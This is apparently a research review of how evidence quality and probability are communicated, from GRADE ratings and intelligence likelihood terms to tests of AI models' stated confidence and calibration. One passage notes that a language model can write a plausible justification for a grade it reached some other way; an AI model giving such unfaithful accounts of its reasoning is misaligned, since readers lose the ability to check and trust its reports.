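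Neither study tested the distinction that GRADE has the strongest case for making, between randomised trials and observational studies. Observational research once suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it for that reason. A large randomised trial then found the opposite. GRADE gives observational evidence a starting rating of "low", which would have given readers a reason to doubt the earlier finding.

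An AI developer cannot cite GRADE's reputation in medicine as evidence that its own "high" labels are accurate, because GRADE's accuracy among randomised trials is modest at best and a new rater would need its own test anyway. Such a test is often easier to run for AI than for medicine. A developer can grade answers to thousands of questions with known answers, whereas Gartlehner and colleagues had to reconstruct the history of 50 medical questions.

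### The case for transparent judgement

GRADE's defenders can reply that prediction was never the main purpose. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) recommends short, transparent tables showing the quality of the evidence and the size of each effect, with detailed reasons for the rating available alongside. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* concedes that every step requires judgement but argues that a systematic method opens those judgements to scrutiny and debate. On this view, disagreement between raters is acceptable if critics can see where it arose. Hartling and colleagues could trace their disagreements to missing thresholds only because they had rated each criterion separately.

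A low grade can also be useful even if it doesn't predict anything. Guyatt, Lima and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certainty of evidence, why?* that when a review finds only low-certainty evidence, no single decision is likely to be best for every patient. A doctor who reads the grade knows to discuss the options with the patient.

Another reply is that GRADE uses thresholds, and an estimate can change a good deal without crossing one. Suppose later trials lower the estimated benefit of the weekly phone calls from 40 fewer readmissions per 1,000 patients to 25. A stability test might count this as a failure, but the benefit would still exceed the panel's threshold of 20, so the conclusion would stand.

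These are good arguments for the procedure, but they are weaker support for the grade on its own, because readers who see only the word "high" treat it as a forecast, as the survey of producers and users showed. The American definition also includes stability, so testing the grades on stability was fair. The people who ran the test were hardly hostile to the method, since two of them belong to the GRADE Working Group, as *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* discloses. In *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, a conference abstract on the same work, Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues still called GRADE a suitable way to convey uncertainty and attributed its poor score to grades that were generally too low.

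AI grades are harder to defend on grounds of transparency, because a one-word grade at the end of an answer gives critics nothing to examine. Adding reasons helps only if somebody checks them against the sources, since a language model can write a plausible justification for a grade it reached in some other way. An AI grade without checkable reasons is worth including only if it predicts well, which GRADE's grades did not do when tested.

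### What readers assume when there is no label

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,140 American adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers adapted a graphic from The Lancet that put the chance of infection at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it, and rated the certainty of this evidence as low. They randomly varied the rating and asked people how trustworthy the information was, how effective they thought eye protection was and how likely they were to wear it.

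In the first experiment, all 949 participants saw the evidence rated either "high" or "low". Those who saw "low" trusted the information 0.6 points less on a seven-point scale, thought eye protection 0.5 points less effective and were 0.4 points less inclined to wear it. These answers did not depend on whether the label referred to the "quality" or the "certainty" of the evidence, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand. People who were better with numbers responded more strongly to the rating.

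The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version with no rating at all. These are the average scores out of seven:

| | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Ratings of trust and effectiveness did not differ significantly between people who saw no label and people who saw "high", but both groups differed from people who saw "low". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. That slightly overstates the result, since the unlabelled scores were about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". They also suggest that people may start from a neutral assumption and react more to bad news than to good. Under either explanation, the "low" label affects ratings more than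 the "high" label does.

The favourable assumption is usually wrong even in medicine. *High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions* (2016) reports that high-quality evidence was uncommon in Cochrane reviews published between January 2013 and June 2014.

It is less clear whether people responded to the label correctly. Those who saw "low" judged eye protection less effective, although the percentages on the graphic were the same. This may be sensible, since weak studies often exaggerate benefits, but the experiment had no correct answer to compare their judgments with. The label affected people's plans less than their trust, and its effect on plans was not statistically significant in the second experiment, so a label may make readers more doubtful without changing their decisions.

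If readers of AI reports behave similarly, leaving a weak claim unlabelled is nearly as bad as labelling it "high". The false West Ham claim had no label. A system that labels only some of its statements could also mislead, because readers may assume that the rest are sound. But vendors have little commercial reason to label weak claims. In the second experiment, a "low" label lowered trust by 0.4 points compared with no label, while a "high" label raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.2. Schneider and colleagues describe a similar incentive in public health, where officials who want people to follow advice may prefer not to say that the evidence is weak.

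### How officials use analytic confidence

Intelligence agencies have a different problem, because their confidence ratings combine several things that affect decisions differently. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) distinguish three: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable analysts could disagree about the probability, and how much the assessment might change with further work.

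Two presidential decisions show why the last of these matters. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was a military facility. But the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that he had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because analysts could not find the programme's other parts. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more, and Bush decided not to strike. The evidence on Osama bin Laden's location was weaker, and analysts disagreed more. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. President Obama still ordered a raid in spring 2011, when the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more and waiting risked losing the target.

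Friedman and Zeckhauser then tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 professionals at the National War College, most of them American military officers, three hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each briefing stated a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound, followed by a sentence on each of the three kinds of confidence. They varied all four statements at random.

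The probability, the level of disagreement and the scope for new information each affected support for action. The effect of the evidence's reliability on support narrowly missed statistical significance, but reliability did affect whether officials thought the action would be hard to defend in public. The scope for new information had its largest effect on whether they wanted to wait and gather more information.

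Disagreement among analysts made officials more willing to wait only when further work was unlikely to change the assessment. In that case, it raised support for waiting from 4.3 to 5.0 out of seven. When further work could change the assessment, support was about 5.2 or 5.3 whether or not the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule, but that is open to question, because work that is unlikely to change the assessment will probably not settle the disagreement either.

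In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on the three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences between the ratings varied in consistent ways from question to question. People with no training in analysis could therefore tell the three kinds of confidence apart.

The experiments do not show that standard labels work, because the officials read full sentences about the evidence and never saw the words "moderate confidence". The decisions were also hypothetical and had no right answers, so the results show that officials use this information but not that they decide better with it.

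Still, they suggest that an AI label should break confidence into parts. "Moderate confidence" leaves an official unsure whether to look for better sources, ask for a second opinion or decide now. A statement that another search could change the answer would be especially useful, if accurate, because an AI system may need only minutes to run one.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Guideline panels know GRADE better than almost anyone, yet they often make strong recommendations based on weak evidence, which GRADE's guidance discourages. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* covers the 43 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE to rate both the evidence and the recommendations. Of the 289 strong recommendations in them, 55% rested on weak evidence, with 95 based on low-certainty evidence and 65 on very low.

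Some of these recommendations may be justified. GRADE's guidance describes five situations in which a strong recommendation can be right despite weak evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* explains that in these cases the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. For instance, low-certainty evidence suggests that testosterone helps prostate cancer spread, and the Endocrine Society recommends against giving it to patients with the disease. But according to *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, the WHO's strong recommendations on weak evidence were often inconsistent with the guidance.

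Grades do influence panels, despite the 55% figure. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which panels were more likely to make strong recommendations when they judged the evidence to be good. But panels can still make strong recommendations on poor evidence, and a hospital manager who reads only the words "strong recommendation" may never learn that the evidence was poor.

The same inflation could easily happen in an AI report where the evidence grade appears in one paragraph and the advice to a minister in the next. Printing the grade beside the advice would at least make the mismatch visible. Software could also flag every firm recommendation based on low-certainty evidence and require whoever signs the report to name the exception that justifies it.

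## Are words or numbers better for stating a probability?

Readers sometimes take a likelihood term to mean the opposite of what the writer intended. In 1961, before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government. In their written report to President Kennedy, they described this only as "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to understand the phrase as "not too good" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*), but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

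### How far readers differ

"Possible" is an especially unreliable word. People use it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to research that Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. In one experiment, people thought "possible" meant a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers often soften bad news, and listeners seem to correct for it.

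Training doesn't solve the problem. Weather forecasters learn to link particular phrases to particular numbers, but the numbers they assign still vary with context as much as other people's do (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*).

Words can also push readers towards a decision. In an experiment cited by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse. This matters for intelligence analysts because their job is to inform decisions without making them.

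### A key elsewhere or a range beside the word

Publishing a scale should help, at least if readers consult it. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the largest test, which Budescu and his colleagues ran with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability, with lower and upper limits. Half the design followed the IPCC's practice of putting the scale in a separate table. In the other half, the numerical range appeared beside the word every time.

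With the separate table, 27% of the estimates fell within the official range, compared with 40% when the range was printed beside the word. Printing the range helped most with the two "very" terms, roughly doubling the rate of agreement. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, gives the example of a sentence saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC means a probability above 90%, but the vast majority of participants put it at around 70%.

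The separate table did so little partly because people rarely looked at it. Wintle and colleagues report that Budescu's participants opened it only one time in eight. They also describe an earlier experiment by Budescu's group in which agreement was 21% with no key, 19% with a separate table and 30% with the range in the sentence, so the table made no visible difference.

Wintle and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from real US intelligence reports. One group saw the probabilities only in words. A second could click on a link to the official table, and a third could see the word's numerical range by holding the mouse over it. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

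| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The first column compares each participant's lower and upper limits with the official ones. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. This measure gives low scores to people who give narrow ranges. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% scores only 40%, even though they have understood the American term, whose official range is 55–80%. The second column is fairer to such readers and shows the same pattern.

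Only 47% of the people given a link clicked on it, and those who did looked up an average of two statements out of eight. Only 46% of the mouse-over group reported using the feature, despite explicit instructions about it. Leaving out those who never consulted the key raises the overlap to 44% for the table and 49% for the mouse-over, still well below the 66% for brackets. Senior officials are unlikely to consult a key more often than volunteers in an experiment.

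Agreement was much higher in this experiment than in Budescu's, probably in part because the American scale is easier to follow. Its bands do not overlap, and its "very likely" starts at 80%, which is closer to ordinary usage than the IPCC's 90%. Wintle and colleagues also cite research in which people interpreted a term better when the writer gave both ends of its range ("66–100%") rather than only one ("above 66%").

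Another way to improve agreement is to change the official ranges to match how people already use the words. Budescu and his colleagues derived new cut-off points from their American participants and tested them on the British and Australian participants' answers. About 40% of the answers agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends that the IPCC adopt such ranges, remove the overlaps and always print the numbers. But part of this gain arises simply because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider, so more answers fall within them. If "very likely" covered everything from 75% up, more readers would interpret it correctly, but they would learn less from it. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also need terms for events that are almost certain or almost impossible.

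A scale doesn't help if writers don't use it. The American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included the official list of likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgements use none of them and give only levels of confidence. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin was trying to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could easily mistake these ratings for probabilities.

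These experiments are strong evidence for printing the range every time. The evidence for keeping the word is weaker, because no version used numbers alone. People seem to understand a range about as well without a word beside it, so the word may add little except familiarity.

### What rounding into bands costs

Turning a number into a word loses information, even for a reader who knows the scale perfectly. Critics of numbers reply that the extra precision was never meaningful. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a leading intelligence textbook about what difference there is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". If analysts can't tell these apart, rounding them to one word does no harm. It could even improve accuracy, because overconfident analysts may make their numbers too extreme.

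Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, the project collected 888,328 percentage forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded the percentages into seven categories to match the official likelihood terms, into three to match the levels of analytic confidence, and into two to match phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

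Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including when the researchers rounded to the seven official terms. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule. A broad range of forecasters could make meaningful distinctions within the official bands, but the best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that broad categories discard the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". Friedman added that precision improved accuracy most for very rare events.

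A small loss of accuracy can matter a lot to a decision maker. Suppose the official from the earlier example, with her three-to-one stakes, receives 200 findings, of which 100 have a 58% chance of being right and 100 have a 78% chance. Both probabilities count as "likely" on the American scale. Giving every finding the average probability, 68%, worsens the Brier score only slightly, from 0.208 to 0.218. If she has the numbers, she acts on the better 100 findings, of which 78 are right and 22 wrong, and gains 12 units. If she has only the word "likely", she can't separate the two groups, and 68% is below her 75% threshold, so she acts on none and gains nothing.

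Numbers also make it easier to check a forecaster's record. Nobody can score "a fair chance", because its author can claim afterwards to have meant almost anything. With official likelihood terms, a reviewer can at least count how often "likely" events happened and compare the result with the term's 55–80% range. But an analyst whose "likely" events happen 57% of the time and one whose "likely" events happen 79% of the time would both pass this test. Percentages allow a stricter test and give the analyst more useful feedback.

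The tournament forecasters had practice, and everyone in the analysis made at least 25 predictions in a year. Their results apply to AI only if the system's own numbers are informative. If a model's answers are equally reliable whether it gives them 90% or 95%, replacing both numbers with the same word loses no information. A developer should therefore test whether narrower bands improve accuracy before displaying them.

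### The case for words

Words have survived decades of criticism partly because, as Budescu notes, most people find them more natural and avoid exact figures that could imply false precision. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007, saying that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Ulmer and colleagues explain, however, that listeners treat round numbers such as 65% as approximate but expect someone who says 52% to mean 52%. An AI system that reports a 63% chance therefore implies that it can distinguish 63% from 60%. Rounding to the nearest five or ten would avoid much of this problem and still give more detail than a scale of seven words.

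According to Ulmer and colleagues, studies have tended to find that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, although this varies with the setting. Senior officers in Norway seem to be an exception. In *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten experienced users of military intelligence, most of them generals or admirals, and eight intelligence analysts. Most of the officers preferred to receive likelihoods in words, but it was unclear how far they connected those words to the official numerical scale. An officer can be comfortable with "likely" because it fits whatever probability he already had in mind.

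The interviews involved very few people, chosen for their experience, and measured preferences rather than understanding. They are still useful because they involved officers and analysts, while almost all the experiments used members of the public. Several officers complained that analysts offered plenty of facts but hesitated to make predictions, and one wanted them to dare to be explicit about uncertainty. All the officers and analysts agreed that it is important to know whether more intelligence would reduce the uncertainty enough to change the decision. Neither words nor percentages convey this.

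People may prefer words to numbers because words are vaguer. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports three experiments on how people describe different kinds of uncertainty. Participants used words more often for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers more often for uncertainty based on how often things happen. This difference shrank greatly when the researchers held the precision of the information constant. If people choose words mainly because their knowledge is vague, a numerical range such as "between 50% and 80%" could serve the same purpose, and it would also show how vague the estimate is.

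Budescu's proposal allows for this. Authors would print the standard range by default but could narrow it when the evidence is good enough, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". However, readers could then easily mistake a standard range for the analyst's own margin of error. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word, and the analyst may have a specific estimate of 78% in mind. A label that gives the estimate first, such as "about 75%, plausibly 65% to 85%", avoids this confusion.

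Another objection to numbers is that readers who are bad at maths may misinterpret percentages, as Ulmer and colleagues accept. But official likelihood terms don't help these readers much, because the terms are tied to numerical ranges that readers still have to understand. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, less numerate participants also matched the official ranges less well, with a moderate correlation of 0.25.

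Analysts can also get used to giving figures. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, where analysts wrote judgements such as "very unlikely (1/10)". At first they resisted, especially the use of percentages, because readers might think the figures were scientifically calculated. Barnes, the official who ran the trial, reported that people got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them. He had promoted the scheme himself, so his account is weak evidence that the numbers improved decisions, but it does show that an intelligence unit can use them for years.

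### Do numbers cost trust?

Officials who publish statistics often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Everyone saw a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. One group also saw a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

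| | Estimate only | With a numerical range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number (out of 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by one point. The range lowered it by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.4. In the second experiment, which used only the unemployment figure, the caveat again reduced trust in the number and the range did not, but this time neither reduced trust in the writers.

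The comparison somewhat favors numbers, because the range showed that the estimate could be wrong by about 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" left readers to imagine the size of the error. In the second experiment, however, changing the caveat to "slightly" or "a lot" and halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. That is worrying for anyone who prints ranges, because readers should react to their width. The experiments also concerned ranges around quantities such as unemployment, so they are only indirect evidence about a label giving the probability that a claim is true.

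Collins and Mandel found that forecasters who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility if they had used a number and the event happened, but earned more if they had used words and it did not. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. A plausible explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like a prediction that the event will not happen, so the forecaster gets more credit if it doesn't and more blame if it does. Developers who want users to judge an AI system by its long-run record therefore have a reason to prefer numbers for low-probability forecasts.

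Words for low probabilities have other problems too. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people's estimates varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13 points). *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that the IPCC's negative terms may also lead readers to doubt the evidence and the scientific consensus behind a statement. A scientist who writes that an outcome is "unlikely" may have excellent evidence for a probability of 20%. Writing "a 20% chance" avoids the negative word and should make this misreading less likely.

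### Do AI systems mean what people mean?

A language model learns words such as "likely" from human writing, so it might use them roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in August 2026 on 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* They gave each model 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for the probability of each as a whole number from 0 to 100. They asked every question ten times and compared the answers with averages from a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of people.

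On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and they agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Some people take "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others a probability near 50%, so few interpret it as meaning the human average.

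For most of the other expressions, the models gave slightly higher probabilities than people did. The size of the gap can be worked out from pairs such as "unlikely" and "likely", whose probabilities would add up to 100% if the words were exact opposites.

| Pair | People's total | Models' total | Average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
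| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

Petridis and colleagues warn that differences between how models and people use probability words could mislead patients. If an AI medical assistant describes side effects as "unlikely", the patient may assume a lower probability than the model uses the word to express. The gap may be slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for this is weak.

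The warning depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. When Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what the terms meant to them, without a surrounding sentence, the average answers were 22% for "unlikely" and 75% for "likely". These add up to 97, almost the same as the models' total and far above the 85 in the older research. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that human usage may have changed since that research. Human studies also disagree with each other. The average for "likely" was 73% when Wintle's participants read it in intelligence reports, but 54% in an earlier experiment by Budescu's group with climate reports. A gap of about five points between models and people is therefore a minor problem compared with the variation among readers.

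Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across attempts, but the models then differed more from one another. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale or gave "impossible" a probability of 50%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, rated "almost certain" at 1% because it estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

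### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave the model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. Then, in a separate query, they gave it that word or phrase and asked for a number. If a model turned 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 72, the error was 8 points. They ran 150 of these tests on each model.

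Some error is unavoidable because a limited vocabulary cannot express every number. Seven evenly spaced terms, used perfectly, would produce an average error of about 3.6 points. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
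| Always answering 50 | 25 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 points |

The best models had little more error than a good seven-word scale would produce. Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than always answering 50. Within the GPT-5 family, the error rose from 4.6 points for the full-size model to 26.8 for the smallest. Companies often use small models for routine work because they are cheap, so a product could use a capable model to write a finding and a small one to summarise it. If the capable model passes on only the word "unlikely", the small one may treat it as a very different probability.

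A good round-trip score shows only that a model is consistent with itself. It could use "likely" for 90% every time and still mislead readers who take the word to mean 70%. The test also used words on their own, while real reports put them in sentences, where whether a model believes the claim can affect how it interprets the word. Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues summarise, found that models interpret the same expression as a higher probability when they believe the accompanying statement is true than when they believe it is false. People have this bias too, but it was substantially larger in the models.

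This could distort an AI summary of human intelligence. Suppose an analyst with a secret source writes that a coup is "likely", but the model's training data make a coup seem implausible. The model may treat "likely" as a lower probability than the analyst meant, and so understate the risk in its summary. The minister could not tell, because the summary would read as a faithful account of the analyst's view. The model could prevent this by including the analyst's number in the summary, or at least quoting the original term with its official range.

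The same approach works for the AI system's own findings. A developer can require the model to give a number and use ordinary software to add the matching official term, so that "likely" has the same range in every report, whichever model wrote it. This makes the estimates easier to read, but the numbers may still be wrong.

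## Do AI systems know how likely they are to be right?

A developer can get a confidence figure for an AI answer by reading the probabilities the model computes as it writes, by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, or by asking the model how sure it is. People who use closed models, which companies run on their own servers, can always use the last two methods but often cannot see the probabilities.

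### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a question offers options A to D, the probability of the token "B" can serve as a measure of the model's confidence in that answer. Collecting this figure takes almost no extra computation, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that commercial services typically withhold it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence, but OpenAI supplied probabilities for only the five most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and the researchers could get no usable probabilities for OpenAI's o3 or for DeepSeek's models.

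Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be C", the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the token "C", even if the reasoning was weak.

To measure agreement, a developer might ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. If nine of them name the same film director, the confidence in that name is 90%. This works with closed models, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. Agreement also measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a false fact and repeats it every time scores 100%.

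Asking an AI system to state its confidence as a number is the easiest method that works with any system, and most of the recent tests use it. ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues), for example, adds an instruction to each multiple-choice question that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. The system generates this number as text, so the number may partly depend on how the request is worded.

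Tao and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of factual questions. The table shows the range of results for GPT-5 mini, a small closed model.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words in an ordinary answer | 0.25–0.48 | 0.54–0.76 |
| Hedging words, after an instruction to hedge | 0.21–0.34 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Stated number | 0.29–0.33 | 0.74–0.81 |
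| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.11–0.26 | 0.71–0.81 |

Agreement between answers gave the best calibration, but stated confidence numbers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well and cost much less to obtain. Hedging in ordinary prose was the worst indicator of confidence, and it is the only one most chatbot users see.

Users of closed models probably lose little by not seeing token probabilities. When Tao and colleagues tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its stated confidence numbers or better, but they were slightly less well calibrated. Michael and colleagues also found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

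What a model's confidence means also depends on when the developer asks for it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidence before a model starts reasoning estimates its chance of solving the question, while confidence afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. An official needs the earlier estimate when deciding whether to give a task to an AI system, and the later one when reading a finished report.

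### Recent measurements

Models from 2023 and 2024 were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them on 1,965 medical exam questions. Average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by at most 5.4 percentage points, and some models were more confident when they were wrong.

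ConfidenceBench tested 15 newer models in 2026. Each answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Someone who guessed every answer and gave 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

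That baseline is harder to beat than it looks. If a model is right 67% of the time, labelling every answer 67% scores 0.22, because outcomes with a 67% chance are harder to predict than outcomes with a 25% chance. A fairer test is whether a model's varied confidence figures score better than a single label equal to its accuracy. The last column below shows this comparison.

| | Share right | Brier score | Score with a flat label |
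|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

On this comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 provided useful confidence figures, although it missed the guessing baseline. Readers would have been better off with a flat label than with Flash-Lite's figures, which were nearly all either close to 25% or above 80%. The two leading models have the same Brier score, but confidence contributed more to Claude's score and accuracy more to Gemini's. The human tester gained the most over a flat label, but this was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is not a standard for people in general.

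The questions about unknowable facts also make the test an imperfect guide to real work. A model can do well on them by recognising that it is guessing, which is probably easier than noticing a subtle mistake in a plausible report.

Michael and colleagues published a larger comparison in May 2026, having registered their analysis plan in advance. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 71% confidence on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and got 45% right. On reading questions from a college entrance exam, it averaged 83% confidence and got 99% right.

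A simple explanation is that as questions get harder, a model's accuracy falls much more than its confidence does. Average overconfidence therefore depends heavily on which questions the testers chose, and a vendor could make the same model look underconfident or overconfident by choosing easier or harder questions.

To control difficulty precisely, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also estimated the chance that their prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US government life tables. The models gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was about 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

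Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on this task. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. This is encouraging, but each question included the width of the margin, and the difficulty of real questions is rarely so clear. Some models had probably also memorised the life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Memorisation cannot explain the whole result, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 clearly used table values in only one of 751 answers and still had a calibration error of just 0.04.

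### Forecasts about unsolved problems

The hardest test so far used unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 problems, most of which turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

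The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by computer. That is impressive, but its own probabilities implied it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

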